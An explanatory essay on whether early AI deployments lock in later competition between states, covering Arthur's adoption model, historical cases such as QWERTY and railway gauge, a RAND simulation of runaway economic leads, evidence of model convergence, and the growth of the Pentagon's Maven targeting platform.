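# Path dependence in AI deployment: whether early large-scale deployments shape later competition

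## What path dependence means and how to recognise it

Path dependence is a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely, even after the original causes are gone. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly to explain why technical standards such as the typewriter keyboard lasted longer than the reasons for choosing them. Competition between states using artificial intelligence may also be path dependent. The first large deployments in a war, or in a contest between governments, may set a pattern that later rounds follow, or rivals may copy what they see, adapt to it and catch up.

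How fast a government should deploy AI depends on whether early deployments determine later competition. If they do, moving quickly makes sense, because a state that waits for another year of testing may fall behind and be unable to catch up. Otherwise, a government that rushes accepts the risks of an immature system for a lead that soon disappears. Some governments have already taken a position. China's 2017 national AI strategy, for example, proposed to build a "first mover advantage", according to the political scientist Michael Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

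A first-mover advantage is a benefit, brief or lasting, that comes from acting first. An early decisive engagement is a first use, in war or in a market, that one side wins clearly enough for observers to expect the result to settle later rounds, though they can be wrong.

The claim that a country is stuck with an early choice of AI also does not mean much unless it is clear which part of the system is meant. A deployed AI system has four layers that its owner can replace separately: the chips that do the computing; the model, which is the trained program that runs on them; the software platform, which feeds data to the model and shows people the results; and the users' procedures, such as who sees an output, who has to approve it, and what training operators get. An air force might keep its software platform for twenty years and change the model inside it every few months. Changing the model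 is easier still if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

### Arthur's model of adoption

The standard account of how a small lead becomes permanent is a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989), he showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best available, and that this technology is then hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies. He had already set out the mechanism in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

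In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users (type R) prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each newcomer chooses whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. A technology's payoff is the user's own valuation of it plus a fixed gain for every earlier adopter of it. This gain creates increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the same technology more attractive to the next user. The gain could come from lower production costs, a larger pool of trained staff, or faults that earlier users have found and fixed.

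Take a type S user who values A at *a* and B at *b*, where *b* is larger, and who gains *s* from each earlier adopter. If *m* people have chosen A so far and *n* have chosen B, then A is worth *a* + *s·m* to this user and B is worth *b* + *s·n*. The user will take A, against their own preference, once

*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*

The lead that A needs is therefore the margin of preference divided by the gain per adopter. Puffert's survey of the economic debate, *Path Dependence*, tabulates a case with a margin of 2 and a gain of 0.1, where A needs a lead above 20. If A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, everyone who arrives afterwards takes A, including those who prefer B. If the gain rises to 0.5 and the margin stays at 2, a lead above 4 is enough.

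Before either technology reaches that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses this comparison to calculate each side's chance of winning from any position. Its formula for evenly split user types swaps the two end points, so it gives A no chance of winning at the lead where A has already won. The figures below correct this error. Suppose type R users have the same margin and gain in the other direction, and a user who faces an exact tie follows their own preference.

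| Gain per earlier adopter | Lead that settles the contest | Average number of adoptions before that happens, from a level start | A's chance of winning from a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 441 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 80% |

Users have the same tastes in both rows. With the weak gain, three early customers give A only slightly better than even odds of winning, and the contest stays open for hundreds of adoptions. With the strong gain, those three customers make A a clear favourite, and the contest is settled after about 25 adoptions. So we can infer little from who moved first without some idea of the gain per adopter, which we can't get from a press release.

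The model also includes conditions under which early leads disappear. With constant or diminishing returns, the market drifts towards an even split, whatever order adopters arrive in. Arthur noted that if payoffs eventually stop rising with adoption, the two technologies can continue to share the market.

People usually point to two sources of increasing returns in AI. In a deployment flywheel, use produces data, the data improves the system, and people use the better system more. A hardware moat is a lead in computing capacity that its holder keeps by reinvesting the income it earns. Both are plausible, but either can stall. If a model trained on ten thousand hours of drone video is barely better than one trained on a thousand, the extra data has added little to the leader's advantage, and a rival with a thousand hours is close behind.

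Arthur's model makes simplifying assumptions that matter for AI. Its technologies have no owners, so nobody cuts prices to win early customers. Its users cannot wait, and they do not care what later users will choose. Most chips and AI models have owners, with large budgets and a strong interest in seeing their own product win. Critics of path dependence built much of their case on the absence of owners in Arthur's model.

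### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

In Arthur's model, users never reconsider their choice, so it describes only how newcomers choose. In real markets, people who have already chosen may want to leave, and they then face a switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing one system with another. Lock-in occurs when this cost is high enough that users stay with the option they adopted, even if a better one exists.

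The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals then brought out designs with no typebars to jam, and some had a more sensible layout, with the letters needed for most English words on the home row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

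David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and was taught on Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices bought machines that typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. He identified three conditions that together produced lock-in: the parts of the system (a typist's memory and the keys) had to fit each other, costs fell as more people used the same layout, and the investment in training a typist was hard to reverse.

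In his account, a manufacturer by the 1890s could cheaply change the keyboard on its machines, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists. The hardware layer was easy to replace, while the users' procedures held everything else in place. If the same is true of a military AI system, the habits of the staff who work with it would last longest, and the model might be the first part to be replaced.

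David also believed that the winning layout, QWERTY, was inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the savings from switching to Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in 1990. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, too little to ever repay the cost of retraining. Puffert accepts this conclusion but also reports an estimate by the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than the early critics and finds that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient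 adaptations to their users' needs.

The claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard has therefore not held up, but David's account of how QWERTY won has held up better. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that typewriter makers could have offered training on other layouts, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that makers did so while QWERTY was taking over.

Their more general argument came a few years later. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence according to whether anybody could have done better:

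- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but it does no harm.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- Third-degree: the choice is inferior and the error was avoidable, because somebody had, or could have had, the necessary information and a feasible way to act on it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that path dependence contradicts standard economics only when it involves an avoidable error, and that such errors should be rare because someone could profit by preventing them. In Arthur's numerical example, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. Each newcomer considers only the current payoff and chooses A, so nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B who understood those numbers would sell it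 below cost to the first customers and recover the loss later. The market goes wrong only if the people who know B's potential pass up that profit and buyers know only their own immediate payoff.

This is a good argument about products with owners and a foreseeable future, but it is weaker where nobody can see the payoffs in advance. Puffert mainly replies that most of the disputed cases are of this kind. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) also objects to the framing. He defines a path-dependent process as one that cannot shake free of its own history, and treats inefficiency as a separate property that only some such processes have.

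David's definition is more useful for AI deployment. An early deployment can determine who holds the contracts, data and trained staff ten years later, even if the system was good. Who won matters more to the losing side than whether the outcome was efficient.

### Telling cause from mere persistence

Suppose one system led the field five years ago and still leads today. It may lead because it came first and feedback then reinforced its lead, or because it is better and would have won from any starting position. The record of which system led each year would be the same in both cases.

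Checking whether the leader is better today does not settle this either, because early adoption can itself make a technology better if it improves with use. Arthur's example is the car engine. In North America, petrol gained its edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were briefly better than the steam engines then available. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, which then received the production runs and engineering effort. Arthur cites later studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable with equal development, though he warns against taking such engineering claims at face value.

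Comparing places that started differently helps to identify path dependence. Railway gauge, the width between the rails, is one example. Puffert describes how George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from a coal tramway near Newcastle to the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge. If Stephenson's gauge had spread on merit, regions with similar traffic should have converged on it whatever gauge their first line used, but many did not. A region's gauge often depended on who happened to build there first, and later lines nearly always matched their neighbours. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards. Spain has kept its own gauge, although it increasingly hampers trade with the rest of Europe, because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

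A forced switch can be just as informative. British railways used very small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research by Scott that Puffert summarises, larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. Some historians have defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited. The railways could not easily replace the wagons because collieries and other firms owned them, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, and a remedy followed quickly. Before that, an observer could have mistaken a century of use for proof of the wagons' quality.

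The first mover sometimes loses. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines with the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to playing time, because VHS used a larger cassette and the first RCA machines could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Work by Cusumano and colleagues, which Puffert also reviews, found that feedback mattered too. Manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and film rental shops later drove Betamax out of the market. Betamax therefore lost its early lead to a better product, and increasing returns then made the VHS lead permanent. Whether a case like this was path dependent depends on which years are being considered.

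Equivalent evidence for AI would come from a government suddenly dropping a supplier, an opponent finding a countermeasure, or two similar armed forces starting with different systems. Without such evidence, a claim about cause rests on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. David makes the same point about his own field, arguing that researchers can test whether a process depends on its history, but that judging how much this dependence mattered requires a counterfactual, which is hard to specify.

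### Why armed forces copy quickly or slowly

Armed forces differ from markets in that they buy rarely, have few suppliers, and cannot go out of business in peacetime. But they have many arrangements of the kind that David came to see as especially durable. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) argues that shared experience gives people consistent expectations of one another, which lets them coordinate without central direction. He also compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lived capital equipment. A reporting format or a chain of approval takes a lot of work to set up and works only as long as everybody uses the same one, so an officer who finds a better format gains nothing by adopting it alone.

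But diffusion and counter-adaptation wear down a military lead. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others by copying, purchase, theft or independent discovery. Counter-adaptation happens when opponents see a capability in use and make changes that reduce its effect. Both happened with the machine gun. Horowitz observes that it favoured the attacker while only one side had it. Once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the guns helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

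Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* to predict how fast military innovations spread, based on how much money and organisational change they require. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive and the technology has no civilian use, as with stealth aircraft. It also spreads slowly if it disrupts what a military sees as its main task, or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots. The first adopter keeps its advantage for longer when an innovation spreads slowly.

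In 2018 Horowitz applied the theory to narrow AI, systems built for one constrained task, and described two scenarios. In one, commercial demand drives progress and military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones. The technology should then spread quickly, because companies copy each other for profit, researchers publish their work, and a finished algorithm is software that takes far less computing power to run than to train. First-mover advantages would be hard to keep. Horowitz compares this scenario to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, which had many contenders and no end point.

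The other scenario involves applications with no civilian counterpart, such as algorithms that coordinate a whole battle at machine speed. Rivals would have to steal or reinvent these. If training also required more computing power than most countries could afford, early adopters would have a larger advantage, and competition would narrow to the few leading powers. Horowitz did not claim to know which scenario would occur. By his account, no military had yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation when he wrote, so he reasoned from older technologies and had no AI deployments to test his argument against.

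In both scenarios he expects organisation to matter more than invention, and his favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy, which invented the carrier in 1918, was also the best in the world with battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they moved ahead of Britain by using the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own.

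By that measure, some uses of AI should be easy to adopt. Horowitz's example is Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to automate the analysis of drone video, which threatened no high-status job. An air force run by pilots would find it much harder to replace piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones, and the current leader may be the slowest to make that change. Learning to use a technology can also take far longer than copying it. The Soviet Union worked on carrier warfare for decades and failed, and the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent at it in 2018, after twenty years of effort.

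## A simulation of when an early AI lead grows or fades

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether one country or project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in AI large enough to let it dominate the world. Sceptics reply that technological leads tend to wear away before they become decisive, because rivals imitate and invest, and organisations are slow to exploit new inventions. But Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive lead could arise even if progress is gradual, and Davidson argued in 2025 that a country could come to dominate simply because its economy grows faster than its rivals'.

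In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tried to work out what would have to be true for each side to be right. He built a mathematical model of two economies, a leader and a follower, that both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. The leader begins with a head start that soon ends. Depending on the strength of certain feedback loops, the follower then catches up, or the gap keeps widening without any further outside push. The second outcome is a very pure form of path dependence. Sytsma calls it a decisive economic advantage if the follower has no feasible policy that would restore the balance.

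### The three gaps

Sytsma tracks a technology gap (how good each side's AI is), a deployment gap (how widely each side uses AI in production) and a hardware gap (how much computing capacity each side has to run AI). He measures each gap as the difference between the natural logarithms of the two sides' levels. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader is at twice the follower's level, and 4.6 means a hundred times. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that was twice as good becomes four times as good.

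Call the technology, deployment and hardware gaps *T*, *D* and *H*, and the income gap *Y*. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly change in each gap is:

Change in *T* = φ + *pT* + β × (the smaller of *D* and *H*)

Change in *D* = ξ + *qD* + ρ*T* − τ × (*D* − *H*, if *D* is larger than *H*; otherwise zero)

Change in *H* = ψ + *rH* + μ*Y*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
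| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware, per year | 0 to 1 |
| *p* | How fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or grows (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *q* | How fast the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *r* | How fast the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
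| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to a lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The technology equation uses the smaller of *D* and *H* because a country learns only from AI it actually runs. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its computers can run, the hardware gap determines how much extra it learns. The last term of the deployment equation acts as a brake only in that case.

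The sign of *p* matters more than anything else in the model. It is normally negative, because knowledge leaks out and followers copy the leader. It is positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that a technological lead grows on its own, which is called an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma calculates income with a standard production formula that gives capital a weight of 0.3 and effective labour a weight of 0.7. Effective labour consists of human workers plus AI workers, with each AI worker counted as between 1 and 16 people. The upper figure assumes that an AI works about four times as many hours as a person and could be up to four times as efficient. The income gap is therefore 0.3 times the gap in capital per worker plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

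A technological lead raises income somewhat more slowly when capital takes time to build up. If the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and their deployment is the same, the leader soon has twice the follower's income, provided investors react at once and face the same cost of capital on both sides. If capital has to build up from savings, the leader starts with about 1.6 times the follower's income and approaches double over a number of years, which gives the follower time to catch up on technology.

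### When a lead outlives the head start

To examine the long run, Sytsma sets the three head-start terms to zero and asks whether the remaining gaps shrink or grow. He does this for four cases, combining fast or slow capital adjustment with hardware that is either plentiful or scarce enough to limit deployment.

With plentiful hardware and fast capital, the technology and deployment gaps determine everything. If *p* and *q* are both negative, the lead grows when

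βρ > *pq*

The left side is the strength of the deployment flywheel. The right side combines the speeds at which the two gaps would fade on their own. If *p* is positive, the lead grows however weak the flywheel is.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Sytsma's. If the technology gap fades at 0.2 a year and the deployment gap at 0.3, the flywheel (β × ρ) must exceed 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the lead to grow. When β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.3, the product is 0.03, and the lead fades with a half-life of about 10 years. When both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the gap doubles roughly every 13 years. If the leader starts with twice the follower's income, and the technology and deployment gaps are already in their long-run proportion, then after 20 years it has about 1.2 times the follower's income in the fading case and nearly 8 times in the growing one.

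Even the weak flywheel lengthens the time the technology gap takes to halve from three and a half years to ten. A lead that has lasted five years may therefore still be fading, and its survival alone is poor evidence that it has become permanent.

Slow capital does not change this inequality. If hardware is plentiful, a lead that would have grown with fast capital still grows, but it takes longer to show up in income.

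Scarce hardware changes the condition. The leader can now learn more only if it gets more computers, and it gets them by reinvesting its income. With fast capital, and with *p* and *r* negative, the lead grows when

βμ > *p*(*r* + μ)

This is the hardware moat in formal terms. Suppose β is still 0.3, the technology gap still fades at 0.2 a year, and the hardware gap fades at the same rate. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the lead dies out. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. The threshold is a μ of 0.08. A flywheel that would keep widening the lead if hardware were plentiful can therefore fail when hardware is scarce, unless the leader spends enormous sums on more of it.

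Sytsma matches a μ of 0.1 to spending 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure every year, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. The bottom of his range, 0.003, corresponds to present spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of world output. In this example, a moat requires spending much closer to the wartime level than to today's. The required spending would be lower with some other values, for instance if the technology gap faded more slowly.

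Scarce hardware combined with slow capital is the most complicated case. The lead still grows if the same inequality holds, but the delays between earning, building and learning can also destabilise the system in ways a single inequality doesn't capture.

If using AI does not improve it (β = 0), neither the flywheel nor the moat can keep a lead growing, no matter how much the leader earns. Data that goes out of date quickly, as battlefield data can, would lower β and weaken both loops.

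### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from the ranges in the table. He divided the runs between fast and slow capital and between head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and followed each run for 20 years. He counted an outcome as extreme if the income gap reached a hundredfold and was still widening. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

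The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Overall, roughly 40 to 60 percent of runs reached the hundredfold gap, depending on the head start and the type of capital. In the runs in the middle column, the leader had on average only 1.3 times the follower's income by year 20, so "decisive" overstates many of the growing leads.

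Making the head start eight times larger hardly changed the share of leads that faded, which stayed at about a fifth. The head start appears in neither of the two inequalities, so it affects how large the gap is by year 20 but not whether the gap grows. In Arthur's model of adoption, by contrast, a lead becomes secure once it reaches a certain size, which gives a government a reason to rush towards that threshold. Sytsma's model gives less reason to rush, because an extra year in front makes little difference in the long run if the feedback is weak, and even a small lead will grow if the feedback is strong.

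The hundredfold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them (96 percent), *p* was positive, meaning AI was speeding up AI progress. The other 82 reached it by accumulation alone, 80 through the hardware moat and 2 through the deployment flywheel. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took around three years.

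The count of two flywheel runs understates the flywheel's strength. With the illustrative fade rates used above, about 77 percent of random draws for β and ρ would make a lead grow if hardware were unlimited. But a leader that keeps deploying more AI eventually runs short of computers. Sytsma classified each run by the loop that was dominant when the run crossed the hundredfold line, so a lead that began with a flywheel and later depended on reinvestment counts as a hardware case. He suggests that the flywheel may start a runaway lead, which hardware then sustains.

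### Early and late responses by the follower

Sytsma also tested two packages of countermeasures by the follower. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and reran them, changing some values from the moment the leader's income first passed five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and hardware growth, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips. "Ecosystem containment" restricts where the leader can sell and use its AI, for example through technical standards or limits on government purchases. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the follower avoided a hundredfold gap by year 20.

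| Response | Situation | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | AI speeds up AI progress | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Accumulation only | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | AI speeds up AI progress | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Accumulation only | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap. The strong version did so by about 1.3 years on average with an intelligence explosion and by almost 7 years without one.

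Sytsma mainly concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of runs if the follower applies it early, and the rate falls quickly as the follower waits. The accumulation runs support this conclusion less clearly, because strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points he tried, while weaker versions lose some of their effect with delay. At the fivefold mark, going from weak to strong denial triples the success rate. A follower facing a hardware moat could reasonably wait for better information, as long as it was prepared to act forcefully afterwards. These figures come from about 80 runs, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

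The measures did poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they were small. Strong denial lowers *p* by 0.06, so if *p* starts at 0.30, it only falls to 0.24, and the lead keeps growing by itself. A policy that cut off most of the leader's research would do better, but Sytsma did not test one.

Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. In the chip trade, the United States currently has that control, but it is ahead of China by the usual comparisons of AI models. Denial fits better if China is pulling away. Sytsma considers that possibility, suggesting that China's capacity to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models.

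### Why the shares are not probabilities

The shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, as he makes clear, and most of all on the range for *p*. The results therefore don't show that an early AI lead has a 50 percent chance of becoming overwhelming.

He drew *p* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion, and their leads could only grow. Nearly four in five of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The relevant figure from the model is therefore about 5 percent for someone who doubts that AI will speed up AI research to this extent, and about 80 percent for someone who is sure it will.

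The lower end of the range has some precedent, since economists commonly assume that research knowledge loses about 15 percent of its value each year. The upper end rests on several guesses. Sytsma started with an estimate by Eth and Davidson that software improvements currently double the effective computing power available for AI about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter for the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up despite copying. This gives about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.50. If the leader kept only an eighth, the upper end would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the runs would have had an intelligence explosion.

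Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence about the values of β and ρ. He let both vary between 0 and 1 to avoid excluding anything important. Drawing uniformly from such wide ranges is a sensible way to find out which outcomes a model can produce, but it doesn't show how likely those outcomes are.

The assumption that AI can fully replace human labour also makes an early lead matter more in the simulation, at least in the near future. Under this assumption, each additional AI worker is as useful as the last, however few people are left to work beside it. In an appendix, Sytsma allows AI and people to be imperfect substitutes. A hundredfold gap is still possible, but a lead in deployment adds little to income while AI does only a small part of a country's work, which is closer to the present situation. Deploying AI then does less to help a country afford more hardware.

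The model's equations are also linear, so copying the leader is no easier for a follower that is far behind than for one that is close. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, as it often does when there is more to imitate, some of the leads that grow without limit in the model would level off at a large size.

The model has only two blocs and leaves out alliances and neutral suppliers. A follower cannot benefit from the leader's progress by buying its AI services. The model measures outcomes as income, and Sytsma leaves open whether a rich leader could turn its money into military or political control, which would depend on deterrence, institutions and government choices. He also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its owners' control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries compete over the net benefits of AI, after subtracting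 the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A hurried deployment could increase those losses, which the model does not include.

### The evidence for convergence

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) disputes that early AI leads last. He argues against governments that want to drop safety rules to stay ahead, and reports how quickly China has caught up. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of competing models. By February 2025, the lead was 1.7 percent. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the difference fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3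 billion.

Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication and researchers moving between companies and countries. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and almost two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open-source. He concludes that first-mover advantages in AI last months.

If we treat the Chatbot Arena lead as a technology gap, it faded at about 1.6 a year, five times the fastest rate Sytsma allowed. The comparison is crude, because a lead in user ratings is not the same as a lead in productivity. But it suggests that the lower end of his range of fade rates may be too slow, which would overstate how common runaway leads are.

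More recent measurements show the gap holding roughly steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* reports that the lag is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although hosting companies that run open models badly may inflate the private figures. We would expect a roughly constant lag if the leading companies keep finding improvements about as fast as others absorb the previous ones. Their lead would then depend on continuing effort, and they would lose it within months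 if they stopped.

All these comparisons concern the model layer. Sytsma responds to the convergence view by arguing that a country can catch up in models and still fall behind in deployment and infrastructure. Efficient training, as practised by the Chinese company DeepSeek, closes the technology gap but does not by itself close the other two. Abiri's own figure of a tenfold difference in infrastructure fits this argument, since a hardware moat would arise from that gap. Epoch AI also reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. But this spending creates a moat only if the extra hardware produces learning that rivals don't get, and if the technology gap narrows while the hardware gap is wide, little such learning seems to be reaching the models.

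So the dispute is mainly about β, how much better a country's AI becomes because the country uses it more. Public model rankings can't be used to measure β because they don't separate improvements gained through use from those made in a laboratory. Comparing two organisations that started with the same model but used it to very different extents would help.

Several writers who doubt that the AI race has a finish line still think some leads will last. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes a national strategy for an "AI diffusion marathon", in which spreading AI matters more than being first to a breakthrough, and rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding discusses a similar theory of how great powers rise in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*. He thinks inventing a technology first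 matters less than many people suppose. Both views treat deployment as the source of advantage, as Sytsma does, but neither requires that advantage to grow without limit.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army's Cyber Institute, applies the argument to armed forces in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He points out that nuclear weapons spread slowly because governments could withhold enriched uranium, even though the physics was in textbooks. AI's ideas spread in weeks or months, and its hardware is on sale around the world. The remaining scarce resources are computing capacity, people who can fit a general model to a military task, and organisations that can adopt it quickly.

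He also shows why a country's lead in hardware may not give it an advantage in combat. Much military AI has to run on ships, in aircraft or at forward bases, with little or no connection to a data centre. It needs different chips and has to use less power, so engineers must adapt each new model to these conditions. In the meantime, an opponent may already be fielding something equivalent. The Pentagon has responded with a directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release.

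## The Pentagon's Maven system, 2017 to 2026

The Maven Smart System is a software platform that US forces use to combine intelligence from many sources, find targets and choose weapons to attack them. It grew out of a narrower project, begun in 2017, to label objects in drone video. The project's first big technology partner left within about a year, yet by September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the system. It is hard to tell why Maven has lasted, because its users seem to like it but it has also acquired most of the ties that could keep a mediocre system in place.

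### How a labelling project became a platform

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017 and put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went into storage unseen. An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

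Google supplied technology at first but withdrew in 2018, after its employees protested against military work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

Palantir competed for years for its role in Maven rather than simply inheriting Google's place, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, wanted to use Maven for artillery and other strikes, and it developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The Department of War says these began in 2020 with a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that ended in an exercise, so soldiers quickly found out what worked. At least 21 companies took part. The contractor ECS Federal managed them and dropped some, and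 the programme sometimes gave competing firms the same task. Two firms, for example, designed user interfaces. Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and of the software that moves a target from one step to the next, and it became joint lead contractor with ECS.

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir up to $480 million over five years to take Maven from prototype to regular use. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the money would cover thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or for a function such as transport. NATO bought a version in March 2025. Two months later the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing expected demand. The Army then merged 75 Palantir contracts into a single ten-year agreement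 worth up to $10 billion, according to Palantir's *PLTR Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. All these figures are upper limits, so the Pentagon may spend less.

The number of users has grown about twentyfold in two and a half years. The first row below is an inference from Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which says the later figure of 20,000 was four times the number in March 2024. The last two rows come from a speech by James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as reported in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

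| Date | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | about 5,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2025 | more than 20,000 | CSIS |
| January 2026 | about 50,000 | Harper |
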